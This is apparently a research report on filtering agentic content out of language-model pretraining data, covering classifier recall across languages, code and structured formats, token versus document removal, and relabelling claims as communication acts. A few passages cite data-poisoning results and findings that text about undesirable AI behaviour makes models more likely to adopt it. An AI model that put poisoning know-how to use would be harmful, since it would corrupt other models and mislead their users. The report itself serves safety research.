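A developer needs human labels even when a classifier has excellent test scores, because many of those scores measure agreement with another model. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled both the training data and the test data for Hephaestus, so the recall of 91.33% only means that fastText flagged 91.33% of the text that Claude labelled as agent data. If Claude wrongly labelled every negotiation "General", a classifier could miss every negotiation without lowering its test scores. A larger test set labelled by Claude would only measure this agreement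 more precisely.

In the filter that Mendu and colleagues built, the combined errors of the two models are worst on pages about hate and violence. The prompted model found 61% of the toxic pages that people had identified in this category, and the small classifier found 44% of the pages that the prompted model called toxic. This gives a true recall of about 27%, under the same assumptions that gave 64% for toxic pages overall. The prompted model also tended to confuse news reports about hateful statements with pages that promote them, and the small classifier learned the same mistake.

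Dobi and colleagues check their labelling model against the majority vote of three people, and keep sending people a random part of each day's sample. For an agentic-content filter, those checks would have to include documents that the filter passed and the large model labelled "not agentic", because otherwise no person would ever see agentic text that both models miss.

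## What would a classifier miss in other languages, code and structured data?

A classifier trained on English prose will probably do worst on text that expresses choices in other ways, such as a Turkish forum thread, a commit history or a chess record. Nobody appears to have measured this for agentic content. The evidence about other languages comes mostly from classifiers for format and educational value, and there is very little evidence about code and structured data.

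### How other languages express goals

English often states a purpose in separate words, such as "in order to". Finnish can do it with a word ending, as in *ostaakseen* ("in order to buy"). Spanish and Japanese speakers often leave out the subject, so a story about someone trying three doors may contain no word for that person. In Tagalog, the form of the verb can show whether an act was deliberate. *Binasag niya ang baso* means she broke the glass on purpose, and *nabasag niya ang baso* means she broke it by accident.

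The word weights that fastText learns from English are of little use in Finnish. AgentTrek's English keyword filter would also reject most Turkish tutorials. A multilingual encoder should do better, because it represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways across languages.

In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works for format. They trained encoders on human-labelled pages in five languages to assign 25 register labels. For each language, they also trained a version without it, and they tested the full version on 11 other languages that were not in the labelled training data. The table gives F1 scores for one encoder, XLM-R Large.

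| Language | With training pages in that language | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 81% | 78% |
| Finnish | 79% | 72% |
| Turkish | 78% | 68% |
| French | 75% | 72% |
| English | 72% | 64% |
| Urdu | | 82% |
| Hindi | | 79% |
| Farsi | | 71% |
| Portuguese | | 67% |
| Chinese | | 66% |
| Norwegian | | 65% |
| Arabic | | 64% |
| Catalan, Indonesian, Spanish | | 61% each |
| Japanese | | 51% |

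Similarity to English doesn't explain these scores, since Hindi and Urdu scored much higher than Spanish and Norwegian. A developer can't guess which languages will be weak and has to test each one. Some of the variation may come from differences between annotators and from the small test sets, which have only 100 pages for Japanese and 160 for Urdu.

Training a classifier on several languages seems to help it label languages it wasn't trained on. In *Beyond the English Web* (2021), a classifier trained only on English scored between 61% and 69% on Finnish, French and Swedish, about 12 to 14 points below classifiers trained on those languages. When Henriksson and colleagues left one of these three languages out of training and used the other four in their set, scores on the omitted language were between 73% and 79% for broad registers. They also had more labelled pages, so the extra languages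 may not account for the whole difference.

A classifier may be unable to score some languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes applying this register classifier to a large web corpus, but only in the 100 languages that XLM-R covers. If an agentic-content filter had the same limit and left unscored documents in the corpus, it would catch none of the agentic content in other languages.

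### Labels made by translation

Most developers can't hire annotators for dozens of languages, so they often rely on machine translation. One method is to label English documents and translate them. *MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this for 17 languages, and the translation cost $18,720. Another is to translate non-English documents into English, label the translations and attach the labels to the originals. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 5 million documents in 100 languages, which took about 750 H100 GPU-hours.

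Training a classifier on translated English teaches it how translators write, and the translations may contain few of the constructions that native speakers would choose. Translating into English keeps the original document but can lose the evidence for its label. "She broke the glass" is a natural translation of both Tagalog sentences, although only one describes a deliberate act. Chen and colleagues tried both methods for selecting text by educational value. Models trained on text selected by the first method averaged 50.96 on multilingual tests, compared with 50.02 for the second, but these scores are weak evidence of how well either method preserves intention.

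Translating a text can also change its score. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same texts in Arabic and Spanish on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings differed considerably between the two languages, especially for scores from 3 to 6, but its judgements about which of two texts was better were much more consistent. Borderline demonstrations would fall in the middle of such a scale, so a threshold there could remove a passage in Spanish and keep its Arabic translation.

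A multilingual classifier also inherits the weaknesses of the English classifiers used to train it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does poorly on narrative and creative writing because the English ones focused on factual text.

Translated test sets can hide these problems. For *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had people rate 511 English documents for educational value, then translated the documents into 35 European languages. Their classifiers did well in most of these languages but noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque. Because every test document began as English, the scores don't measure how well the classifiers handle pages originally written in Irish or Basque.

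The comparison of languages by Johnson and colleagues has a similar limit. They used NarraBERT to score 10,000 web documents each from English, Arabic, German and French for narrative features. German and French were closest to English, while Arabic scored higher on grounding in place. But the non-English documents came from a collection already machine-translated into English, so NarraBERT processed only English text. The result suggests that stories on the web have similar features in these languages, but it is not evidence that NarraBERT would work on Arabic text.

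### English pages with other languages in them

A pipeline that sorts whole documents by language will label an English page with a Spanish paragraph as English. An English classifier may then ignore the Spanish paragraph, even if it describes how someone got a visa after two refusals.

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched 240 billion tokens of English, German, Spanish and French for documents that mix languages. About 2% of the corpus mixed English with one of the other languages. In 72% of the mixed documents, the passages in different languages were related in meaning but weren't translations of each other, as in forum discussions and pages with foreign quotations. Another 14% contained translations, and the rest mixed unrelated text, such as an article with a French notice about Flash Player.

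To find candidates, the researchers identified the language of each sentence and calculated the entropy of the mix:

H = −P₁ log P₁ − P₂ log P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the text in each language, weighted by sentence length. A large model then checked every document with H above 0.1. With natural logarithms, that threshold corresponds to about 2% of the text being in the second language. A 5,000-word page could therefore contain nearly 100 words of Spanish, enough for a demonstration, without being checked. Small amounts of missed text can matter, since OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from text that an English-only filter had failed to remove.

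Deleting every page that mixes languages would damage other abilities. When Shao and colleagues did so, their models' average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the pages with translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only the other related mixtures raised it to 12.4. Forum-style mixtures may still matter, since *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that replacing all documents that contain code-switching (alternation between languages) lowered benchmark scores by about 5 points. The two projects may define the category differently. Scoring each sentence or paragraph with a classifier for its own language would make it unnecessary to delete these pages, but would require identifying languages throughout the corpus.

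### Code

Software projects contain many records of people pursuing goals, mixed with text that only looks similar. These examples are invented.

| Text | Example | Narrow definition | Likely problem for a prose classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit history | "Cache profile pages" / "Undo caching, users saw old photos" / "Cache public pages only" | Demonstration | Each message on its own records one choice |
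| Issue thread | "It starts with the plugin off, so I'm turning the settings back on one by one." | Demonstration | Long error reports surround the useful sentences |
| Comment | "Wait two seconds, or the printer drops the first page" | Depiction | One line among hundreds of lines of code |
| Script | Commands that stop a server, copy its database and restart it | Procedural text | The same commands could appear in an engineer's log |
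| Instructions for a coding agent | "Run the tests before you commit. If one fails, fix the code, not the test." | Procedural text | The file never describes anyone acting |

An engineer's log usually includes the computer's output between commands, and the next command may respond to that output, whereas a script contains commands that its author chose in advance. A classifier trained only on command names would confuse logs with scripts.

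Instruction files for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md, tell an AI system how to pursue goals. A developer worried about a tendency might therefore want to remove them, even though they fall outside the narrow definition. A blocklist of AI-related terms could also miss them, because many address the agent only as "you".

Developers often don't run text classifiers on code at all. They usually collect code from repositories, separately from web pages, and filter it with other tools, such as checks for duplicates, licences and automatically generated files. A score for educational prose means little for a Python file. Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers by using each to select the multilingual text for a model with 7 billion parameters. That text made up 16.5% of the training tokens, and the English, code and mathematics were identical in both runs. If a developer used an agentic-content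 filter in the same way, its recall on code would be zero, however well it did on web pages.

### One decision sequence in three formats

Suppose Lena and Omar are playing chess, and Lena wants to checkmate Omar on the square f7. The table shows the same four moves in three formats. In the chess record, "Q" means queen and "N" means knight. In the version written in JSON, a common data format, a "ply" is one player's turn.

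| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| Prose | "With her bishop already aimed at f7, Lena brought out her queen to threaten mate. Omar blocked it with a pawn, so she moved the queen to f3 to renew the threat, and he blocked again with a knight." |
| Chess record | `3. Qh5 g6 4. Qf3 Nf6` |
| JSON | `[{"ply":5,"from":"d1","to":"h5"}, {"ply":6,"from":"g7","to":"g6"}, {"ply":7,"from":"h5","to":"f3"}, {"ply":8,"from":"g8","to":"f6"}]` |

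All three are demonstrations under the narrow definition, because Lena makes two choices that her goal helps to predict. The other two lack most of the cues found in the prose.

| Cue | Prose | Chess record | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Named | Implied by the order | Implied by odd and even numbers |
| Goal | "To threaten mate" | Missing | Missing |
| Verbs of action | "Brought out", "blocked", "moved" | Missing | Missing |
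| Reason for the second queen move | "So" | Missing | Missing |
| Piece | Named | A letter, or none for a pawn | Missing |
| Order of choices | Present | Present | Present |

To recognise from the JSON that a player is pursuing checkmate, a classifier would have to track the board from the first move, since nothing else shows that the piece on d1 is a queen. A small encoder trained on web prose is unlikely to do that. It could still learn that files with "ply", "from" and "to" are usually game records and flag them all. This would work for chess, where nearly every record shows deliberate play, but not for JSON in general, because a weather station's readings can have the same structure as a shopper's clicks.

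Other structured formats have different gaps. A web server's log mixes the actions of many visitors, so one person's search for a kettle may be scattered over thousands of lines. A table of someone's share trades loses the order of the decisions if it is sorted by company. Film subtitles, unlike chess records, contain plenty of talk about goals but leave out the actions, which happen on the screen. The line "Try the other one" may be the only trace of a burglar moving from a locked door to a window.

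### Remedies and their costs

Multilingual encoders are the easiest to add. Ali and colleagues attached several small classifiers to one encoder, whose weights they left unchanged, and processed about 11,000 annotations a minute on a single A100 GPU. Running the encoder takes most of the compute, so adding an agentic-content classifier to an existing system would take little more. A multilingual classifier may be less accurate than one built for a single language, though. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2026) compared encoders by how closely their ratings of educational value matched a large model's ranking. The best Romanian encoder had a correlation of 0.767, against 0.671 for multilingual BERT, an old model.

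Sharing an encoder also leaves the problem of thresholds. In languages missing from its training data, the classifier that Sabolčec and colleagues built could still tell encyclopedia-style text from ordinary web pages, but it gave lower scores overall. If a classifier for agentic text did the same, a single threshold would let more of that text through in those languages. Sabolčec and colleagues selected the top 10% of documents in each language, but this would be a poor rule for removal because the share of agentic documents varies by language. If 20% of a language's documents are agentic, removing the top 10% catches at most half of them, even with a perfect ranking. If only 5% are agentic, at least half of the documents removed should have been kept. It would be better to set each language's threshold using a labelled sample from that language.

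A developer could train a separate classifier for each language or format, but rare ones have few examples. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a classifier for each language and found that one of their two training collections had too little Danish to use. They kept 65% of the Danish documents, compared with 10% of the German ones, to have enough text left for training. A developer removing agentic content would face the same pressure to filter less strictly in languages with little text. For formats, the developer also needs a way to send each file to the right classifier. Negoiță and colleagues note that the limited variety of formats in their training data makes their classifier less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

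A program could parse files before the classifier scores them. It could convert the chess record into "White moves the queen to h5. Black moves a pawn to g6," and group a server log by visitor. This restores actors and verbs, but not Lena's goal. A chess engine could add that each queen move threatens mate, but most formats have no equivalent tool. Somebody also has to write and maintain a parser for every format, and many JSON files have their own structure. A large language model could describe unfamiliar files instead, but it would cost far more to run and might invent a purpose for a routine backup.

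The labelling prompt should contain the annotators' questions about choices and goals, not a list of words like "plan" or "try". Ali and colleagues found that large models given English instructions could rate documents in other languages directly, with little variation between languages for most models, so translation may be unnecessary. The large model would still have to recognise a demonstration in a log or a game record, and the developer would need people who understand those formats to check its labels.

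### Reporting recall by language and format

A single recall figure hides all of these gaps. If group g contains a share w_g of the corpus's agentic text, and the filter removes a share r_g of it, overall recall is

R = Σ_g w_g · r_g

The following numbers are invented.

| Group | Share of agentic text | Recall | Share of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 80% | 90% | 39% |
| Prose in other languages | 12% | 60% | 23% |
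| Code, never scored | 6% | 0% | 29% |
| Structured data | 2% | 10% | 9% |

The filter's overall recall is 79%, but a developer who tested it only on English prose would report 90%. Code contains 6% of the agentic text but 29% of the agentic text that the filter misses.

Each figure should also be reported with its sample size. If a filter removes 18 of 30 Japanese demonstrations, its measured recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 77%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take roughly 370 demonstrations. At a prevalence of 5%, people would have to label about 7,400 random Japanese documents to find that many. Doing this for every combination of 20 languages and four formats would take nearly 600,000 labels.

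Reporting results by language and by format, instead of for each combination of the two, would reduce 80 groups to 24, but it could hide a problem such as poor recall on Japanese logs. Small languages can share a group if the developer lists which languages it includes. Text that is not run through the classifier should have its own row, with its size in tokens.

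## Should a filter remove whole documents or only passages?

When a classifier finds agentic content, the developer has to decide how much text to delete, from individual tokens to the whole document. Deleting less leaves more text for the model to learn from, but the developer has to know exactly where the agentic content begins and ends, which is harder to determine for a plan than for a medical term.

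### Tokens lost and tokens missed

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 200 of the documents each contain a 100-token passage in which someone pursues a goal. That makes 20,000 agentic tokens and 980,000 others. The last three rows of the table assume that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the documents or tokens it should keep.

| What the filter removes | Agentic tokens missed | Other tokens lost |
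|---|---|---|
| Every document with an agentic passage, no errors | 0 | 180,000 |
| Only documents that are mostly agentic, no errors | 20,000 | 0 |
| Only the agentic passages, no errors | 0 | 0 |
| Documents, 90% recall | 2,000 | 178,000 |
| Passages, 90% recall | 2,000 | 19,600 |
| Passages, 70% recall | 6,000 | 19,600 |

At the same error rates, removing whole documents discards nine times as much non-agentic text as removing only passages. But if passages are harder to classify, as the last row assumes, removing passages leaves three times as much agentic text in the corpus.

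If a fraction a of a document is agentic, deleting the whole document removes (1 − a)/a other tokens for each agentic one, which is nine tokens when a is 10% and one when a is 50%. Suppose a developer can only keep or delete whole documents, and considers missing an agentic token ten times as bad as deleting another token unnecessarily. That developer should delete any document that is more than 9% agentic. The 200 documents in the example are just above this threshold.

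Mixed documents are common, at least for medicine. Rathi and Radford found that 23% of the documents in their educational web corpus contained no medical tokens and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The other 40% contained a little medical text, like the documents in the example. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

### Removing medical tokens

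Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens using sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features that each respond to something fairly specific. One model described each feature, another picked out the medical ones, and 600 remained after a quality check. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

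A small classifier, trained on 8.2 million labelled tokens, labelled the full corpus. It combines a language model that processes text left to right with one that processes it right to left, because the words on both sides of "virus", for example, help show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web text was 89.4%.

They then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text but excludes the model's predictions of them from the training loss. Token removal also excludes these predictions, but it replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the masked words from how they are used.

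The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, token filtering worsened predictions of biology papers less than document filtering did when both worsened predictions of medical papers by the same amount. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would have needed less than 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the model trained with document filtering.

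The difference also showed in the models' answers. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained on filtered documents correctly mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers to see how quickly the lost knowledge came back. Undoing token removal took about nine times as much text as undoing document filtering, and about four times as much as undoing loss masking.

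In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a smaller advantage for token removal. In their models, with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, it took 1.26 to 2.16 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering. It also raised error on biology questions more, but with both filters that rise was between about a quarter and a third of the rise on medical questions at every model size. By this measure, token removal was stronger than document filtering but no more selective. Rathi and Radford's comparison tests selectivity more directly because they varied the thresholds of both filters.

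Glarou and Jaggi propose using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one extra step makes the model worse at predicting them. At the largest model size, this took 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering alone. Applying the extra steps only to medical tokens preserved more of the model's biology knowledge but made medicine easier to relearn. With agentic content, such a method would make classifier errors more harmful, because it would train the model to be worse at predicting wrongly flagged documents.

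### Noisy labels and refusals

An agentic-content classifier would probably make more mistakes than a medical one. Rathi and Radford tested how much mistakes matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, although further increases had less and less effect.

Coarse labels did less damage. A token classifier trained by giving each token the label of its sentence or document was only slightly worse as a filter, though the gap grew with model size. A large token classifier could also outperform the small one that produced its training labels, which a document classifier could not do.

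For agentic content, this suggests that people could label whole passages and let the classifier learn which tokens matter. But this approach probably works for medicine because "catheter" appears mostly in medical documents, so the wrongly labelled tokens around it average out. The words in "She tried the side door" appear in every kind of text, so a classifier might never learn which of them to remove.

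Filtering can also affect how well a developer can control the model afterwards. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

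Their explanation is that a model can easily separate words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. They contrast this with toxic language, where earlier studies found that models trained on less of it were worse at recognising it. Toxic and agentic text both consist mostly of ordinary words in a different context. A model that had seen few manipulative conversations might therefore be harder to train to refuse to manipulate people, even though token removal made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions.

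### Plans that span many passages

Rathi and Radford suspect that their results extend to filtering against misaligned behaviour, such as removing stories about AI systems that turn on people, but they didn't test this. The main reason for doubt is that a classifier can usually recognise a medical term, such as a drug name, from the sentence around it, whereas a goal may appear in one paragraph and guide what someone does for the next twenty pages.

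A novel can meet the narrow definition, which requires at least two choices, even if none of its scenes does. Suppose a character named Teresa decides to get her brother's half of the family hotel. In the next scene she offers to do his accounts, several pages later she lends him money for a boat, and later still she recommends a lawyer. Each scene contains only one choice, along with a good deal of conversation about other things.

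The corridor example shows why adding up separate scores wouldn't solve this. A single step east is exactly as likely to come from the agent as from the coin-flipping device, because the agent's goal could be at either end:

½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5

The evidence of an agent is in how the steps fit together, so a classifier that scored each step separately would never find any, while one that read ten steps together would put the probability of an agent at 0.95. Twenty pages of a novel come to about 8,000 tokens, but the models in Rathi and Radford's token classifier read at most 1,024 at a time.

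Even when a classifier finds the right passage, the surrounding text can reveal what was removed. If the filter cuts the scene with the loan, the remaining text still shows that Teresa wanted the hotel and that her brother later signed over his half to settle a debt. A model that infers the loan will predict the signature better, so training encourages this inference. A placeholder might make the inference easier by showing that something is missing.

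If a filter removes the passages where an agent makes choices but leaves its goal and the outcome, the document still depicts agentic behavior but no longer demonstrates it. That may be enough to reduce a model's skill at acting agentically, but probably not its tendency to do so.

Another weakness of loss masking is that a masked passage still helps the model predict what comes next. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated what a model learns by predicting a token from what it learns by using the token as context. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus with either random tokens or plausible ones chosen by a small language model. Plausible replacements did less harm than random ones when the model had to predict them, but more harm when it only used them as context.

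Yuan and colleagues knew exactly where the plausible replacements were, but masking them didn't reduce the harm. Marking them as unreliable in the model's input undid about 40% of it. The harm in this experiment was worse prediction of clean text, not a dangerous skill, but the result still suggests that masking Teresa's scenes would not stop a model from learning to use them, because most agentic text is also fluent and fits its surroundings.

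### Removing lines

*FinerWeb-10BT* works with lines, a unit between documents and tokens. It split 20,000 web documents into 328,472 lines, or about 16 per document. GPT-4o mini processed up to 15 consecutive lines at a time and labelled each one either as clean or with a description of what was wrong with it, such as "copyright notice" or "call to action". This produced 547 different descriptions, which the researchers cleaned up and sorted into eight categories. In the final labels, 86% of the lines were clean. Two people who checked 726 lines agreed fairly well with the model about which were clean, with an average kappa of 0.73.

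The researchers then trained a small encoder on the labels and filtered a corpus of 10 billion tokens. GPT-2 models trained on the filtered text did better on HellaSwag than models trained on the original, and reached the same scores sooner, even with up to 25% less data.

In the worked example, each document would have about 16 lines of 62 or 63 tokens, so a 100-token agentic passage would touch two or three of them. Removing those lines would discard between 25 and 88 other tokens per document, compared with 900 for removing the whole document. Line removal would also leave complete sentences, which token removal often doesn't.

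But most of the lines that this filter removes, such as menus, copyright notices and advertisements, have little to do with the text around them. The small encoder therefore worked well on single lines, even though GPT-4o mini had seen the neighbouring lines. An agentic line, however, may make no sense alone. "So I sent him the photographs" looks like small talk unless the classifier has also read that a landlord just refused to return a deposit. An agentic-content filter could still remove single lines, but its classifier would have to read the surrounding text to choose them.

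The best unit probably depends on the format. A help thread usually keeps each attempt and its result close together, so removing individual posts would preserve the rest of the page, though a reply such as "Well done for taking him to court" would give part of the story away. For logs, the natural unit is one person's session. Novels and memoirs are better removed whole or kept whole, because their plans are spread out and their gaps are easy to fill. Removing all creative writing would cost few tokens, though it might harm the model's understanding of stories. (Agent trajectories raise the same question when only some of their steps are harmful.)

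### Rewriting instead of removing

In the Scientist AI proposal, a method called epistemic contextualization relabels text instead of removing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the method as teaching a system to tell "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true".

Bengio and colleagues (2026) require every record in the training data to be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that someone said something, along with the source and date. The examples below are invented.

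| Original text | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A weather station's reading of 14 °C | "The temperature at the harbour was 14 °C at noon on 4 March 2025." | Factual observation |
| "This landlord never returns deposits." | "A user of a tenants' forum claimed on 4 March 2025 that this landlord never returns deposits." | Communication act |
| "I'll get my money back whatever it takes." | "A user of a tenants' forum wrote on 4 March 2025: 'I'll get my money back whatever it takes.'" | Communication act |

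The new labels would have little effect on their own. An ordinary language model trained on the third record would still have to predict the words inside the quotation marks, so it would learn to continue them much as before. The Scientist AI instead estimates the probability that a statement is true. When a record reports a claim, the system must also assess whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation for why the person made it.

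Bengio and colleagues argue that this favours explanation over imitation. If a hundred tenants complain about the same landlord, the single hypothesis that he keeps deposits explains all their posts, whereas treating each post as a separate event requires a hundred explanations. Training should therefore push the system towards hypotheses about the world. The tenant's determination would be one more thing to explain, perhaps by their needing the money for another flat, and training would not push the system to adopt that determination.

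Rewriting would keep the information that a filter removes, including how Teresa got the hotel. Bengio and colleagues say that one could, in principle, recover ordinary next-word predictions from a model trained on the rewritten text by asking it about every possible continuation. Anyone who asked the right questions could then still use the model to imitate an agent. So rewriting aims to change what a model tends to do, and a developer who wants to remove a skill would still need a filter.

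Much of this is untested, as Bengio and colleagues leave the algorithm unfinished and the experiments to future work. They assume that hypotheses about the world will usually explain the data better than hypotheses about what people say, and that the system will understand factual statements on subjects where it has seen almost nothing but claims.

The second assumption is especially uncertain for goals. The system can check its understanding of temperature against measurements, but it can't check its understanding of intentions by observing them directly, since the paper classes them as unobservable. It would have to learn what "Teresa wants the hotel" means from what people say and do. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether a system gives consistent answers when the same claim appears as a fact, as someone's statement, in a paraphrase and in translation.

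LawZero supports the case with Anthropic's finding that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way. This is evidence of the problem, but not that rewriting the text would solve it. The closest evidence for rewriting comes from an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, where marking unreliable tokens worked better than masking them, though most of the harm remained.

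Rewriting would also be expensive, because having a model write out every document again would take far more computation than having a large model label them all. A developer could not save money by starting from an existing language model, because the Scientist AI's predictor has to learn from rewritten data from the beginning. Bengio and colleagues do, however, suggest fine-tuning an existing model on rewritten data as an experiment, which would be a much cheaper test of whether the method reduces imitation.

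## How much would escape, and does the remainder matter?

Whether a filter removes documents, lines or tokens, some agentic text will get past it. If a corpus has N tokens, a share π of them is agentic, and the filter's recall is r, then

residual = N · π · (1 − r)

In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens that is 10% agentic, a filter with 95% recall leaves 50 billion agentic tokens, as much text as 500,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. If the filter removes only agentic text, those tokens make up about 0.55% of the filtered corpus, down from 10%.

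The table gives the residual in billions of tokens for other values. The prevalences roughly match the earlier estimates for each definition.

| Agentic share of the corpus | 80% recall | 95% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (recorded trajectories only) | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10% (narrow definition) | 200 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 45% (broad definition) | 900 | 225 | 45 | 4.5 |

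A filter for demonstrations would leave in the data roughly 3.5 trillion tokens that meet only the broad definition, and the row for the narrow definition doesn't count them.

It isn't clear whether the number of agentic examples that escape the filter matters more than their share of the corpus. If the share matters more, a developer can double the corpus without improving the filter, but if the number does, the filter has to improve as the corpus grows. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) favours the second view, citing data poisoning experiments in which the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. That result may not apply to ordinary demonstrations, because they show people pursuing many different goals, while an attacker writes every poisoned document to teach the same response.

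### The price of higher recall

Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter shows how much precision can fall when a filter is tuned to catch the last few points of recall. The table gives three thresholds for the same document classifier. The precision in the middle row is calculated from the classifier's F1 of 0.78.

| Threshold | Medical documents removed | Medical documents left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
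| Top-scoring 5% of tokens | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Highest F1 | 85% | 15% | About 72% |
| Top-scoring 20% of tokens | 99% | 1% | 45% |

Glarou and Jaggi filtered at the 20% threshold, so more than half of the documents they removed weren't medical. They used the 5% threshold only to choose their negative examples.

If an agentic-content filter had the same trade-off in the 10-trillion-token corpus, moving from the highest-F1 threshold to the strictest one would cut the residual agentic text from 150 billion tokens to 10 billion. It would also remove about 880 billion more tokens of other text, or roughly six for each extra agentic token removed. The real ratio for agentic text would probably be higher.

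### Languages that got past a filter

GPT-2 learned some French from the very small amount that got past its English-only filter. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports that a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the corpus. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the corpus size as 40 gigabytes, so about 0.025% of it was French. Researchers who trained translation systems without paired sentences typically used about 500 times as much French.

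After seeing a few example pairs in its prompt, GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU when translating from French to English. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. GPT-2's score was far below the 33.5 achieved by the best system trained without paired sentences. It scored only 5 BLEU from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. The remaining French text taught GPT-2 much more about reading French than about writing it, probably because it already knew English well and could use that when translating into English.

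If demonstrations made up 10% of the pretraining data, a filter would have to remove about 99.8% of them to make them as rare as French was in GPT-2's corpus.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, tested how such text affects models of different sizes. They began with the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, where about 1.4% of the text samples mixed English with another language and 0.34% contained at least one sentence and its translation. That came to more than 30 million translated pairs in 44 languages, none put there on purpose. The pairs were good training material. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

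The researchers then trained smaller models, removing one more kind of text each time and replacing it to keep the total the same. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
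| No mixed-language text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half and barely affected the larger model's. Even after the English-only filter, the larger model kept 72% of its original score, while the smaller model kept 9%. If agentic ability follows the same pattern, a filter that succeeds in a small experiment could fail on a large model trained on the same remaining data.

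Briakou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned from foreign text that the language detector missed, or from the similarity between English and other languages written in the Latin alphabet. The second explanation would apply even if the filter were perfect, so this result is not clear evidence that the missed text matters. It also fits the finding that the English-only model could translate only from languages in that alphabet. That model was much worse at translating out of English, so the filter did remove some abilities.

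### How quickly a few misses matter

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, while trying to keep it from learning Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could choose what share of the Spanish escaped the filter. The model's predictions of Spanish improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. The researchers measured prediction error, not whether the model could hold a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how many documents would restore an ability.

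Filtering looks more effective in their second experiment. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, leaving out the articles that Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. The remaining articles on medicine and chemistry still contained some biology, but the filtered model predicted biology articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 5% of the computation.

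These results are compatible, because a model can learn much more from a small residual than it would under a perfect filter and still learn far less than it would from the full corpus. Shilov and colleagues warn against being too reassured by the second result, because the largest models learn more from each example.

They also tried a stricter filter that removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model then predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model trained with 4% of the computation, barely lower than the 5% under the narrower filter. But for those neighbouring subjects, the figure fell from 93% to a third. A developer who extends an agentic-content filter to recipes and repair guides, to catch the demonstrations hidden among them, might make a similarly bad trade.

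As an alternative, Shilov and colleagues propose training on the unwanted text but confining what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, which the developer then deletes. In their experiment with Spanish as the unwanted text, once the model had learned to store Spanish in that part, it tended to store what it learned from unlabelled Spanish stories there too. The rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000. On Wikipedia, the method made learning general knowledge about 5% less efficient.

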